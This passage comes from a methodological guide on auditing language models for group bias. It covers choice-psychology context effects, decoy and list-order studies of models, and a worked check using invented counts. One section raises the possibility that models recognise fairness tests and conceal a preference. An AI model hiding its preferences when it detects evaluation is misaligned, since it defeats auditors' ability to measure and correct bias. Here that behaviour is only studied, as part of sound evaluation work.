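If the model treats the refugee groups as near-duplicates, veterans now come first, with twice the share of any other option, even though the model still picks some group of refugees 60% of the time. Adding up the refugee shares would correct this error. If the model instead follows Luce's rule, adding them up creates an error, because splitting refugees into three options is enough to raise their total to 82%. The auditor can tell which case applies by also asking the question with refugees as a single option. If refugees get 60% there and the three shares also sum to 60%, it is safe to add them.

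Duplicates also matter for an auditor who tests several labels for each group. If one prompt included "rich people", "wealthy people" and "upper-class people", the model's choices would be split among them, and each could be chosen less often than "poor people" for that reason alone. The auditor can avoid this by putting alternative labels in separate versions of the question.

### The similarity effect

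Options that are similar but not identical can also compete in this way. In the similarity effect, a new option draws choices disproportionately from the options most like it. In 1972, the psychologist Amos Tversky proposed an explanation he called elimination by aspects. The chooser picks one feature, or aspect, discards every option that lacks it, and repeats the process until one option remains. *Elimination by aspects*, an online reference entry, gives the example of a traveller who first rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then those too far from the beach, then those with poor reviews. In Tversky's theory, the order of the aspects is partly random, and more important aspects are more likely to come first.

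A model that works this way might be asked whether nurses, doctors or teachers should have priority for a flat. The aspect "works in education" has weight 3 and belongs only to teachers. "Works in health care" has weight 2 and belongs to both nurses and doctors, who each also have one aspect of their own with weight 1. Aspects that both options in a pair share make no difference, so the model chooses evenly between any two. With all three options, the weights sum to 7, and the model starts with education, and so chooses teachers, 3 times in 7. It chooses nurses and doctors 2 times in 7 each.

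| Option | Nurses and teachers only | All three, Luce's rule | All three, elimination by aspects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 50% | 33% | 43% |
| Nurses | 50% | 33% | 29% |
| Doctors | none | 33% | 29% |

A pairwise audit of this model would find no preference, while an audit that listed the three occupations together would find that the model favoured teachers by 14 percentage points. Both audits would report the model's answers correctly.

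*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* describes a related rule, in which the chooser first picks an attribute and then picks one of the options that have it. This rule is the same as Luce's when no two options share an attribute, but that is rarely true of lists of groups. On a list of nationalities, for example, Danes and Norwegians have much more in common with each other than with Bolivians.

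A similarity effect can arise even when everyone chooses consistently. If half of all travellers always drive and the other half take whichever bus comes first, adding a red bus will halve the blue bus's share and leave the car's unchanged. Simonson and Tversky point out in *Choice in Context* (1992) that differences in taste can shift the relative shares of two options even when each person always chooses what they value most. Similarly, when an auditor pools answers from several models, or from several versions of a prompt, the pooled shares may violate independence even if each model has a stable ranking on each version.

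### Regularity and the attraction effect

Regularity is a weaker condition than independence. It requires only that adding options never makes an existing option more likely to win. In symbols, if every option on list *S* is also on a longer list *T*, then for any option *x* on *S*,

P(*x* | *S*) ≥ P(*x* | *T*).

Luce's rule satisfies regularity because a longer list can only increase the sum in the denominator. The bus example also satisfies it, since the car stays at 50% and the blue bus drops. Any group of people who each choose what they value most satisfies it too, provided the mix of people stays the same, so differences in taste cannot explain why an option gains share when the list grows.

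In 1977, Luce described regularity as the only general property of choice probabilities that no experiment had disproved. Huber, Payne and Puto disproved it in *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (1982) with what later researchers called the attraction effect. They asked 153 business students to choose a car, a restaurant, a beer, a lottery, a camera film and a television set from options described by two attributes each. One beer cost $1.80 and had a quality rating of 50, while its competitor cost $2.60 and had a rating of 70. They then added a decoy, such as a third beer at $1.80 with a rating of 40. This beer is clearly worse than the first, but not clearly worse than the second, because it is cheaper.

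Almost nobody chose the decoys, but adding them made people more likely to choose the options that beat them. One car's share rose from 44% to 66%. The average gain was 9.2 percentage points, and the share rose in 18 of 24 comparisons, contrary to regularity. When 93 of the students chose again two weeks later without the decoys, the difference was only about 3 points. Huber and colleagues thought that many had repeated their earlier answers.

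Simonson and Tversky ran a version with real rewards. They offered students $6 or an elegant Cross pen and told them some would receive what they chose. Other students could also choose a lesser-known pen that the researchers had picked because it was ugly.

| Option | Two options | With the unattractive pen |
|---|---|---|
| $6 in cash | 64% | 52% |
| Cross pen | 36% | 46% |
| Unattractive pen | none | 2% |

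The 10-point gain for the Cross pen was only marginally significant, so this experiment is better as an illustration than as proof.

Huber and colleagues considered several explanations. One was that a beer with a rating of 40 stretches the range of quality from 20 points to 30, which might make the competitor's 20-point advantage look smaller, but stretching the range further did not strengthen the effect. Another was that people may compare the options in pairs and count the wins, so the decoy gives the target an extra win. In *Choice Based on Reasons*, Simonson (1989) argued that people look for a choice they can defend, and "it is better than that one" is a good defence. In his study of 372 students, a cheap beer's share was 31% with no decoy, 43% when the decoy was worse than it, and 19% when the decoy was worse than its competitor. The effect was larger among students who expected to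 justify their choices to the class. Auditors often ask a model to explain its answer, and this result, though it comes from people, is a reason to check whether asking for an explanation changes the size of any context effect.

### The compromise effect

Simonson also predicted and found a compromise effect, in which an option is chosen more often when the list makes it the middle one. Across five product categories, an option's share averaged about 17.5 percentage points higher when it was in the middle, and 9 of the 11 differences were statistically significant. Simonson and Tversky repeated the test with Minolta cameras, using pictures, descriptions and prices from a shop catalogue.

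| Camera | Two cameras | Three cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Basic, $169.99 | 50% | 22% |
| Mid-range, $239.99 | 50% | 57% |
| Top of the range, $469.99 | none | 21% |

Among people who chose one of the two cheaper cameras, the mid-range model's share rose from 50% to 72%, which breaks independence. Its share of all choices rose from 50% to 57%, but with just over 100 people in each condition, a 7-point rise is about one standard error. The experiment therefore gives little evidence against regularity, and a compromise effect can occur without breaking regularity.

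It still conflicts with the idea that each person picks the option they value most. If people chose that way, an expensive camera should mainly attract those who would otherwise have bought the mid-range one, since it is closer to that camera than to the cheap one. Simonson and Tversky showed that, under plausible conditions, the middle option should lose relatively more than the cheap one. Instead, the cheap camera lost over half its share. They suggest this happens because disadvantages count for more than equal advantages. A middle option has only small disadvantages against its neighbours, while each extreme has a large one against the other extreme.

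An option can have this effect even if nobody can choose it. In one of Simonson's tests, the questionnaire described an extra calculator battery but marked it as unavailable. A 12-hour battery received 40% of choices when it was an extreme option and 66% when the unavailable battery put it in the middle. So if an auditor mentions a third group in the background to a question but allows only two answers, the third group may still affect the model's choice.

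### When the list carries information

It is sometimes reasonable for a choice to change with the list. The economist Amartya Sen argued that a chooser can learn something about the options from the menu itself. In his example, a person would accept a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea rather than go home, but goes home when the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The tea is the same, but the person has learned something about the host that makes leaving the better choice.

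Huber and colleagues describe two other cases from Corbin and Marley. A woman in a small town may avoid a hat if the shop has a second copy, because a neighbour could buy it. Adding a duplicate of one hat therefore raises the chance that she buys a different hat, which violates regularity. A diner who never orders the most expensive main course becomes willing to order that dish once the restaurant adds a more expensive one. Both people follow sensible rules that depend on all the available options.

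A researcher can call a context effect an error only after ruling out that the list of options was informative. Simonson and Tversky did this by first showing everyone five microwave ovens, then asking some people to choose between two of them and others to choose among three. Adding the less attractive third oven raised the share of one of the original two from 43% to 60%. Everyone had already seen all five ovens, so people learned nothing new about the market from seeing the third one on the list.

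Auditors can use the same method. Suppose a model splits evenly between veterans and refugees for emergency housing, but favours refugees once the list includes "people sleeping outdoors tonight". The model may have inferred from the addition that the question is about urgent need, and that refugees are more likely to lack shelter. To test this, the auditor can state in both versions of the question that priority should go to those in most urgent need, and give the same facts about each group's housing. If adding the third group still shifts the choice between the first two, that explanation is much weaker.

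Such a shift is harder to defend when the question is how much people's lives are worth. Adding Norwegians to a list gives the model no information about whether a Kenyan's life is worth as much as a Peruvian's. At most, the model can infer something about the purpose of the question. Even when the shift is reasonable, a preference that depends on the list cannot support a general claim about two groups in an audit.

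### How well the attraction effect replicates

Researchers disagree about how much the attraction effect matters outside the laboratory. Early critics suspected that people relied on the decoy because the attribute values meant little to them. Simonson reports that explaining the values in more detail reduced the effect in a 1987 experiment but did not remove it. Simonson and Tversky then gave people real paper towels and facial tissues to inspect. Each person chose among a good towel, a good tissue, and a poor version of one of them. The good towel was chosen by 63% of people when the third option was a poor towel and 52% when it was a poor tissue. The good tissue was chosen by 42% when the third option was a poor tissue and 28% when it was a poor towel.

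Frederick and colleagues (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, argued that the many successful demonstrations of the effect were misleading because most described the two main options with a small grid of four numbers. People may treat such a grid the same way whether its numbers describe televisions, politicians or romantic partners, and real purchases are seldom presented like that. Yang and Lynn also reported failures to replicate the effect in 2014. Huber and colleagues replied the same year that the effect appears reliably when experimenters keep the main features of the original design. Valkanova and Yordanov (2024), in *Irrelevant Alternatives Bias Large Language Model Hiring Decisions*, found the effect in two older OpenAI models. They accept Huber and colleagues' reply and cite evidence of the effect in primates, frogs and amoeba-like organisms.

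The two positions are compatible, because the effect can be reliable with numerical grids and fragile with photographs or prose. Some audit materials resemble the grids. For example, an applicant profile that reads "6 years of experience, test score 82" is similar to the descriptions of beers in Huber's study. The effect is therefore possible in audits that use short numerical profiles, but the consumer studies don't establish that it occurs with long documents such as two-page résumés.

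### Which audits each effect can reach

The attraction and compromise effects require options that differ on attributes, so that one can be worse than another or lie between two others. The names "Kenyans", "Peruvians" and "Norwegians" don't specify any attributes, although a model might supply some, such as national income. The similarity effect requires only that some names are closer in meaning than others.

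| What the model sees in one prompt | Duplicates and similarity | Attraction and compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more group names | Can change the answer | Can change it only if the model supplies attributes |
| Three or more described people | Can change the answer | Can change the answer |
| Two options | Added items can change only the fitted scores | Added items can change only the fitted scores |
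| One person | Cannot change the answer | Cannot change the answer |

All these effects can therefore occur in Lukk's sets of four or five requests for aid, but not in the sets of two. An auditor who needs longer lists can keep an attraction effect from looking like racial bias by swapping the names between résumés. Suppose a model picks two résumés equally often when it sees only those two, but picks the first 60% of the time and the second 38% when a decoy resembling the first is added. If the first always has a White name and the second a Black name, the audit shows a 22-point racial gap that comes entirely from the decoy. If the auditor swaps the names in half the prompts, each name is picked 49% of the time.

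The last two rows of the table hold only when every question starts a new conversation. Simonson and Tversky found that people's earlier choices affected later ones. Students chose between a computer with more memory and one with less after seeing other pairs of computers. When extra memory had been expensive in those pairs, 52% chose the computer with more memory, compared with 18% when it had been cheap. The students may have been making a sensible inference about prices, but a similar shift occurred with gifts of cash and book or music coupons, where the earlier pairs gave no information about prices. In that case, 73% chose the gift with more cash after one set of pairs and 47% after the other. If an auditor asks a model 50 pairwise questions in one conversation, the first 49 are part of the context for the last.

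## Testing whether the option list changes a model's answer

A researcher can test whether the option list matters by changing one item on it and asking again. *Measuring the Machine* (2026), which puts questions from the World Values Survey to language models, illustrates this with a question about the importance of family. A model might give "very important" a probability of 84% and "not very important" 7%. If the researcher removes "not at all important", an answer the model almost never picks, those figures might become 75% and 15%. The odds between the two answers would then fall from 12 to 1 to 5 to 1, even though their wording hasn't changed.

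A drop like this can have several causes. Removing an option can move the others up the list, and many models favour particular positions. Many models also answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. On a rating scale, removing the lowest answer makes the next one the bottom of the scale, which can change its meaning. A good test has to separate these causes from an effect of the list itself.

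### The Jev experiment

Rajput and colleagues designed their October 2026 test of Jev, the commercial model that returns a probability for each option, to rule out position and run-to-run variation. Jev had to label customers' questions to a bank, requests to a digital assistant, and news stories. Each text had one correct label, A. The researchers paired it with B, the wrong label that Jev had rated highest in a separate run with all the labels. They then added a third option, C, of one of five kinds:

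- a label from an unrelated subject, such as a news topic for a question about a bank card
- a random label from the same set
- the label closest in meaning to A
- the label closest in meaning to B
- a paraphrase of B

The researchers asked about A and B in both orders and about each set of three options in all six orders. A comes before B in half of the orders, so averaging the answers over all of them cancels any advantage that either option gets from its position.

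They also asked many questions more than once, because Jev's probabilities vary slightly between identical calls. Some shift in the log-odds of A against B will therefore appear even if C has no effect. To remove this noise, they calculated for each text

(shift)² − (*r*₂² + *r*₃²) / 2,

where *r*₂ is the difference between two repeats of the two-option question and *r*₃ is the same for the three-option question. On average, noise inflates the squared shift by the variance of the first measurement plus the variance of the second. The difference between two repeats contains the noise twice, so its square averages twice the variance, and halving the sum gives the amount to subtract. Suppose the log-odds shift by 0.40 and the repeats differ by 0.20 and 0.30. The result is 0.16 − 0.065 = 0.095, and its square root, 0.31, estimates the systematic shift. A figure from one text is unreliable, so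 Rajput and colleagues averaged over hundreds of texts before taking the square root.

The table gives the results for the bank questions. The shifts are in nats, the unit of natural log-odds. They cover only contested texts, those where both A and B had received at least 5% in the separate run. The last column covers all the bank questions.

| Added option | Systematic shift (nats) | Odds change by a factor of | Share taken by the added option | Top choice changes |
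|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated label | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Random label | 0.20 | 1.22 | 0.1% | 5.8% |
| Label similar to A | 0.31 | 1.36 | 1.0% | 5.3% |
| Label similar to B | 0.32 | 1.38 | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Paraphrase of B | 0.52 | 1.68 | 10.4% | 14.7% |

A shift of 0.52 nats would turn an even split into 63–37, and a shift of 0.20 nats would turn it into 55–45. Across the bank and assistant tasks, the noise in the same comparisons was 0.15 to 0.17 nats. The effect of unrelated labels was therefore only slightly larger than the noise, but it is still striking because Jev gave those labels almost no probability. When the researchers repeated a question, the top choice changed about 1% of the time.

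The direction of the shifts fits the similarity effect. A label resembling B drew probability from B and moved the odds towards A by 0.10 nats when it came last and 0.18 when it came first. An attraction effect would have moved the odds towards B. But the options were labels without attributes, so the experiment was not a full test of attraction.

### Duplicates, long lists and separate questions

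Adding a paraphrase of B lets a researcher compare Luce's rule with elimination by aspects. In the contested texts, A started with 65.6% and B with 34.4%. Luce's rule predicts that adding the paraphrase will cut A's share to about 49%. Elimination by aspects predicts that A will keep its share and the two versions of B will split the rest equally. A kept 64.0%, close to what elimination by aspects predicts, but the paraphrase received only 12.4%, about a third of the two versions' combined share rather than half.

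Neither rule is right for Jev, though combining the two versions of B nearly restores the original result. The odds of A against the two versions combined were about 10% lower than the original odds of A against B. An auditor who compared A with only the original wording of B would have seen the odds of A rise, and by much more than 10%.

Longer lists produced larger shifts. When Rajput and colleagues padded the list with unrelated labels, the shift grew from 0.26 nats at 4 options to 0.68 at 32 and 1.02 at 255. A shift of 1 nat multiplies or divides the odds by about 2.7, so a probability of 70% could rise to about 86% or fall to about 46%. Padding with labels from the same subject had a smaller effect, reaching 0.80 nats at 255 options.

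Jev's answers no longer depended on the list when the researchers asked a separate yes-or-no question about each label. Extra options then moved the ratio between two labels' scores by at most 0.02 nats. But the label with the highest "yes" probability was correct 8.7 percentage points less often than the label Jev chose from a list. Questions about groups usually have no correct answer, so an auditor cannot directly measure this loss of accuracy there. The loss still suggests that separate scores and choices from a list may not measure the same thing.

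Jev is a specialised classifier, so its figures may not apply to an ordinary language model. Rajput and colleagues also tested a small open model, Qwen3.5-4B-Base, by putting all the options in the prompt and reading the probability of each label, which is closer to how auditors question chatbots. Adding one option shifted the model's odds by a factor of two to three (0.70 to 1.10 nats). However, the model chose correctly between A and B only 55% of the time on contested texts, so its preferences may have been too weak to withstand any change to the prompt. In a third system, which scores each option independently before comparing them, the odds shifted by only 0.01 to 0.03 nats.

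### Hiring with a decoy

In 2024, Valkanova and Yordanov looked for the attraction effect in hiring. They told GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to act as a recruiter and choose between two applicants, each stronger in one of two equally important qualifications. For a nursing job, the target applicant had 3 years of clinical decision-making and 6 of patient care, while the competitor had 6 and 3. A third applicant, the decoy, had 2 and 5, which is worse than the target on both counts but better than the competitor on patient care. They used six jobs and presented the applicants in every order.

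The decoy raised the target's chances in all six jobs with GPT-3.5 and in five of six with GPT-4. The exception was the mechanical engineer job, where a different decoy, with the same degree as the target, did produce the effect. A warning that explained the bias and advised how to avoid it made no significant difference on average.

A further experiment used "his" and "her" to make the target and competitor opposite genders, and varied the decoy's gender. With GPT-3.5, the decoy helped the target significantly more when the two had the same gender. In two of the six jobs, a male decoy lowered the female target's chances of being chosen, although she was better than him. With GPT-4, the decoy's gender had no significant effect on average, but opposite effects in different jobs may have cancelled out.

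An auditor could mistake this effect for a preference between men and women. If a pool contains many men, some of them clearly weaker versions of others, the weaker men may raise the stronger men's chances. The model would then recommend men more often than if the pool held only the strongest man and the strongest woman. This could also happen outside an experiment, since a recruiter's database may hold both a current and an outdated CV for the same person. Valkanova and Yordanov point out that applicants could exploit the effect by submitting a second, inferior CV.

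These results are now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has long since replaced both models. The tests were also limited to six jobs and two-line applicant profiles. Published replications on current models are hard to find, so auditors should test for the decoy effect rather than assume that today's systems show it.

### Portfolios and written answers

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, tested independence alongside five other conditions for consistent choice. Twelve models chose between investment portfolios described by their expected return and risk. For the independence test, the researchers added a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than either of the first two. They converted the resulting shift in log-odds into a score,

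2 / (1 + e^|shift|),

which is 1 if the odds stay the same and 0.5 if they change by a factor of three.

Scores ranged from 0.122 for Google's Gemma 4 31B to 0.920 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Buchanan and Foster call independence the weakest of the six conditions, but in their results 11 of the 12 models scored lower on reflexivity, which requires a model to treat two identical portfolios alike. Most models failed that test because they favoured one position or label. Every model passed the test of preferring a portfolio that was better in both respects. GPT-4o had no cycles in its preferences but scored 0.301 for independence.

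A low score doesn't always mean that the model changed its choice. If the probability of the preferred portfolio falls from 99.9% to 98.5%, the odds fall by a factor of 15, which gives a score of about 0.12. The score also tends to be lower when preferences are stronger. Buchanan and Foster trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in the intended strength of their preferences. Each time that strength doubled, the independence score fell, from 0.95 to 0.86 and then to 0.50. Sampling noise can also lower the scores of the Claude and GPT models, because random differences in either direction reduce the score. The researchers had to estimate these models' probabilities from samples, with 50 draws for each three-option question. They read Gemma's probabilities directly, so sampling noise cannot explain Gemma's result.

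Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured how often preferences reversed instead of measuring odds. They asked two Llama 3 models to judge written answers to a prompt, first with answers A, B and C, then with A, B and D. Replacing C with D keeps the list the same length, so any change must come from the content of the third answer or from chance. When the third answer came last, the preference between A and B reversed in 10.5% of cases for the smaller model and 7.1% for the larger. When it came first, the rates were 17.0% and 13.5%. Similar labels and paraphrases also influenced Jev more when they came first, which is a good reason to test every order. Tripathi and colleagues do not report how often the preference reversed when they repeated the same list, so some of these reversals may be noise.

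### Larger models and reasoning

Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, found that neither larger size nor reasoning before answering reliably made models less sensitive to context. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of a product after reading a sentence that presented the purchase as either a treat or routine. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium version when the sentence presented the purchase as a treat.

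Sun and colleagues changed the sentences around two fixed options, so their results are only indirect evidence about option lists. The largest of Google's Gemma 3 models was about three times as sensitive to these changes as the smallest, while the two largest of Alibaba's Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smallest. Turning on step-by-step reasoning did not reduce this sensitivity in the Qwen models and significantly increased it in two of the four. Some of the sensitivity is reasonable, because a customer who wants a treat may well prefer higher quality.

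*Overwhelmed by Choice* (Lin, Seth and colleagues, 2026) tested models on lists of 5 to 160 options. Models found the correct answer less often as the list grew, even when prompts asked for reasoning. Padding the prompt with irrelevant text did not reproduce the pattern, so length alone cannot explain it. On long lists, models also had more trouble finding correct answers that appeared later. Combining answers from several shuffled lists recovered about 20 percentage points of accuracy at 160 options, as did choosing within small batches and then among the winners. Shuffling is safer for an audit of many groups, because choosing in batches makes each group's result depend on which groups it is compared with first.

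### Applying the results to groups of people

Most of these experiments concern message labels, portfolios, products or written answers. Only the hiring experiment included a cue to a social group in the option list, and even there the choice was between individuals with different qualifications. The claim that adding Norwegians to a list would change a model's choice between Kenyans and Peruvians is therefore an inference.

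The option list may or may not change a model's answers about groups. List effects have appeared in very different tasks, and in Jev they appeared even when the options were only names, which is how audits often present groups. Questions about groups also have no correct answer to keep a model's choice stable, so more of its choices may be close enough for a small shift to reverse them. On the other hand, developers train many chatbots to treat groups equally, and a model that applies such a rule firmly may ignore the rest of the list. An auditor can use a short check to find out whether the list changes a particular model's answer to a particular question.

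### A minimal check: add, remove, split

The check needs two groups that the model chooses between fairly evenly. If the model picks one of them every time, the auditor cannot estimate the odds from samples. Take the earlier question of whether refugees or veterans should come first for emergency housing. The auditor makes three changes:

1. Add one group to the pair. A group that resembles one of the original two makes the more demanding test, since similar labels moved Jev's odds more than unrelated ones did.
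2. Remove one group from the full list that the audit will use, preferably the one the model picks least. If the odds among the remaining groups change, the audit's results hold only for the full list.
3. Split one group, for example by replacing "refugees" with "Syrian refugees" and "Ukrainian refugees", and compare their combined share with the share of the undivided group. As a control, list refugees under two different names. If two names have the same effect as two nationalities, the likely cause is the extra entry on the list and not the model's view of Syrians or Ukrainians.

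The auditor asks each question in a new conversation. With two or three groups, the auditor can use every order equally often. Five groups have 120 possible orders, so the auditor can use a random selection, as long as each order is paired with one in which the two groups of interest are swapped.

The auditor then runs each version twice. The table shows invented results for the first change, with 600 answers per run.

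| List and run | Refugees | Veterans | Single parents | Log-odds, refugees against veterans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two groups, first run | 360 | 240 | none | 0.41 |
| Two groups, second run | 348 | 252 | none | 0.32 |
| Three groups, first run | 240 | 210 | 150 | 0.13 |
| Three groups, second run | 234 | 216 | 150 | 0.08 |

Repeating the same list changes the log-odds of choosing refugees over veterans by at most 0.08. Adding single parents to the list lowers them by 0.26 on average, which takes the odds from 1.44 to 1.11. The standard error of this shift is 0.09, calculated as the square root of the summed reciprocals of the four pooled counts for refugees and veterans. The shift is almost three times its standard error, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Refugees still lead, but an auditor reporting the size of their lead would need to say which list was used.

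If the shift is no larger than the variation between repeats, the auditor can say only that the check found no effect large enough to detect. A shift of 0.20, the size that an unrelated label produced in Jev, is a 5-point change when the two groups are evenly matched. Detecting it takes about 1,570 answers per version, as with the 5-point gap in the housing-repairs example, and more if the model often chooses the added group. An auditor who can see the model's probabilities needs far fewer calls. Repeating the original question at the end of the audit, as Rajput and colleagues did, also helps because a developer may update the model during the audit.

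## Asking one at a time, side by side, or with a neutral answer

Showing a model one case at a time rules out context effects, but judging an applicant alone is a different task from choosing between applicants. A model can favour a group in one task and not in the other. An auditor who puts groups side by side must also decide whether to let the model call them equal, which can determine whether the audit finds any preference.

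### How people judge options alone and together

Psychologists call judging options together joint evaluation, and judging them one at a time separate evaluation. In *The Evaluability Hypothesis* (1996), Christopher Hsee asked people how much they would pay for a second-hand music dictionary. One dictionary had 10,000 entries and looked new, while the other had 20,000 entries and a torn cover. The one that looked new got higher offers when each person saw only one dictionary, but the larger one got higher offers when people saw both. Hsee's explanation was that some attributes are hard to judge in isolation. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot for a music dictionary, but they can tell that a torn cover is a defect.

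Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2016) applied this idea to hiring in *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*. People acting as employers picked candidates for a maths or verbal task, knowing each candidate's sex and past performance. They relied more on stereotypes about which sex is better at the task when they judged one candidate at a time, and more on performance when they compared candidates directly.

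In that experiment, comparison helped because the candidates' performance differed. In a matched audit, the candidates differ only in the cue to their group, so a comparison can bring out only that cue. A side-by-side audit might therefore enlarge a bias that barely shows when the model is asked about each candidate separately. It might also make the test so obvious that the model treats everyone the same, and researchers have observed both effects.

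### Aid requests rated, ranked and funded

Lukk designed FairFund-Bench to test whether question format explains the conflicting results of earlier audits. In one of those audits, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B preferred women when choosing from a set of job candidates, but gave women lower salaries when assessing candidates one at a time.

Lukk wrote 75 requests for help with medical costs, rent or education, and used names to signal four racial groups and two genders, which made 600 versions. Each of the 14 models did three tasks:

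- rate a single request from 1 to 5
- rank a set of requests by priority
- divide $10,000 among a set of requests

The sets were either transparent or disguised. In a transparent set for race or gender, the requests were identical except for the names. In a disguised set, each name came with a different request, and Lukk rotated the names so that every group appeared with every request equally often. No single disguised prompt looked like a test of bias, but averaging over many prompts still isolated the effect of the names.

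| Group, compared with White claimants | Rating, in points | Ranking, in places |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.09 higher | No clear difference |
| Hispanic | 0.06 higher | 0.044 lower |
| Asian | 0.05 higher | 0.067 lower |

The reversal is clear only for Asian claimants. Black claimants lost their advantage in the rankings without falling behind, and the confidence interval for Hispanic claimants just includes zero. The gaps are small: a difference of 0.067 places equals dropping one place in every 15 lists. Because the models always rated requests singly and ranked them in sets, the reversal could come from seeing other requests or from the switch from rating to ranking.

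Format had a much larger effect in the money task. In transparent sets that varied race or gender, the median model gave everyone the same amount every time. The main exception was Grok 4.20, which split the money equally in only about a third of the sets that varied race. In disguised sets, the median model's rate of equal splits fell to 2% for race and 28% for gender. The average racial gap rose from $36 to $121, and the average gender gap from $25 to $102. The $121 gap is about 5% of an equal share, which was $2,500 in the racial sets.

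Part of that increase may be noise. Lukk averaged absolute gaps, so chance alone produces an average above zero unless a model always splits equally. For example, if the amounts varied randomly by about $500 around each request's usual share, Lukk's 120 disguised racial sets would show an average gap of about $50 between two groups even without bias. The transparent sets clearly hid some differences in treatment, but the $121 may overstate the bias.

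The reason for a claimant's hardship mattered more than the claimant's name. Models gave $469 more when the cause was outside the claimant's control, such as a layoff, than when it was the claimant's own choice.

### The same test in hiring, lending and triage

Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They took 12 applications or patient descriptions from each field, added the 40 names Lukk had used, and sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated single cases, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked sets of four. Unlike Lukk, Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties in the rankings.

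The study's main test, fixed before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants would reverse between rating and ranking. It did not, and none of the 36 planned comparisons remained significant after statistical correction.

A result like this can mean that there is no gap or that the audit was too small to find one. An equivalence test helps tell these apart. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies inside it. If it does, the data rule out a gap as large as the margin. Vohra and Ravikiran used gaps that Lukk had published as their margins.

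| Hiring task | Gap between Black and White applicants | Margin | Largest gap the data allow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points in favour of Black applicants | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking | 0.008 places in favour of Black applicants | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The ranking result includes 12,000 candidate placements that Vohra and Ravikiran added after seeing that their first sample was too small. The rating result only just passes, because the more usual 95% interval extends to 0.092, slightly beyond the margin.

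Even after these tests, the models may really give Black applicants slightly higher ratings, because the gap favored them in four of the five models in hiring and was almost the same size in lending. In the rankings, the audit could reliably detect only gaps of at least 0.132 places in lending and 0.232 in triage, about 2 and 3.5 times the margin. The ranking margin also came from Lukk's result for Asian claimants, but the equivalence test compared Black with White applicants, for whom Lukk had found no ranking gap. A small ranking penalty for Asian job applicants is therefore still possible.

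Vohra and Ravikiran also tested their method by planting gaps of known size in the triage rankings. It estimated a planted gap of 0.50 as 0.48 and a gap of 0.10 as 0.08. The interval for the smaller gap ran from −0.07 to 0.22, so the method could not reliably detect gaps as small as the ones in dispute.

### Why both studies can be right

Lukk's claim is about aid requests, while Vohra and Ravikiran's is mainly about hiring. A model might treat names differently when judging who deserves charity than when judging who is qualified for a job. To test this, Vohra and Ravikiran gave Lukk's requests to their own five models. Asian claimants ranked 0.064 places lower than White claimants, close to Lukk's 0.067, and Black claimants again received higher ratings. But both confidence intervals included zero, so the rerun is weak evidence that the materials explain the difference.

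Another possible explanation is the rule against ties. Lukk's ranking task required a strict order, although some models gave tied ranks anyway, in 6.8% of the transparent racial sets. A model that would otherwise have ranked identical requests equally had to put them in order, and that order might depend on position or on a weak association with a name. Vohra and Ravikiran suggest that part of Lukk's reversal may come from forcing an order.

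Banning ties is unlikely to be the main cause of the penalty for Asian claimants. When Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties, the models they tested never used them in disguised sets, so a ban should make little difference there. Yet by their recalculation of Lukk's data, the penalty was larger in disguised sets (0.075 places) than in transparent ones (0.050).

These results are easiest to reconcile if any effect of names on current models is small and depends on the task. Lukk found small gaps in one field, and Vohra and Ravikiran ruled out some gaps of that size in other fields. Neither result supports the general claim that models favour or penalise a racial group.

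### Identical applications and the first position

In Vohra and Ravikiran's transparent sets, where only the names signalled different races, the models tied all the candidates every time. They also tied every set in which the candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties don't depend on race. The models may have been giving equal ranks to otherwise identical applications, as the instructions allowed, rather than recognising a test of racial bias and hiding a preference.

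The models' recognition of the test could still explain the results. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models to explain in their own words what a request was for, the models described 89% of the racial sets, 89% of the hobby sets, and 2% of the disguised sets as fairness or bias tests. A multiple-choice version of this question was misleading, because when the answers included "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 74% of disguised sets that contained no racial comparison.

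The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as any group difference that Vohra and Ravikiran could measure. The candidate listed first gained 0.11 places on average, or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest group difference in the rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, although the data can't establish that the order effect is really larger.

Balancing the order is right for measuring a preference between groups, but the people who use the product will still experience the position effect. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically, the same surnames will benefit every time. An auditor of that software should run the balanced test, then repeat it with the order the software uses.

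A comparison between formats can also mislead if the groups receive different applications. Vohra and Ravikiran made this mistake in a side test of two reworded instructions. One rewording seemed to lower Black applicants' ratings by 0.32 points relative to White applicants'. But the schedule had paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 points under the original wording, while those with White names averaged 3.39. When they compared the same applications, the effect shrank to 0.01 points.

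### Dialect side by side

Lukk changed both the task and the number of cases in the prompt. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used the same five-point scale whether models rated tweets separately or in pairs, so it better isolates the effect of comparison. Each of its 2,019 pairs matched a tweet in African American Vernacular English with a crowd worker's translation into Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets on twelve traits, such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

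When the models rated tweets separately, they generally gave the Standard English versions higher scores for good traits and lower scores for bad ones. Showing the models both versions together widened most of these gaps. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Effect size here is the average difference within a pair divided by the standard deviation of those differences, so it can rise just because a model becomes more consistent, but the average distance between the two ratings also rose.

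The increase did not appear consistently in other versions of Llama, and all three main models are now old. Some of the traits, such as "articulate", also describe the writing itself, and a crowd worker may tidy up a tweet while translating it. A difference in those ratings may therefore partly reflect style.

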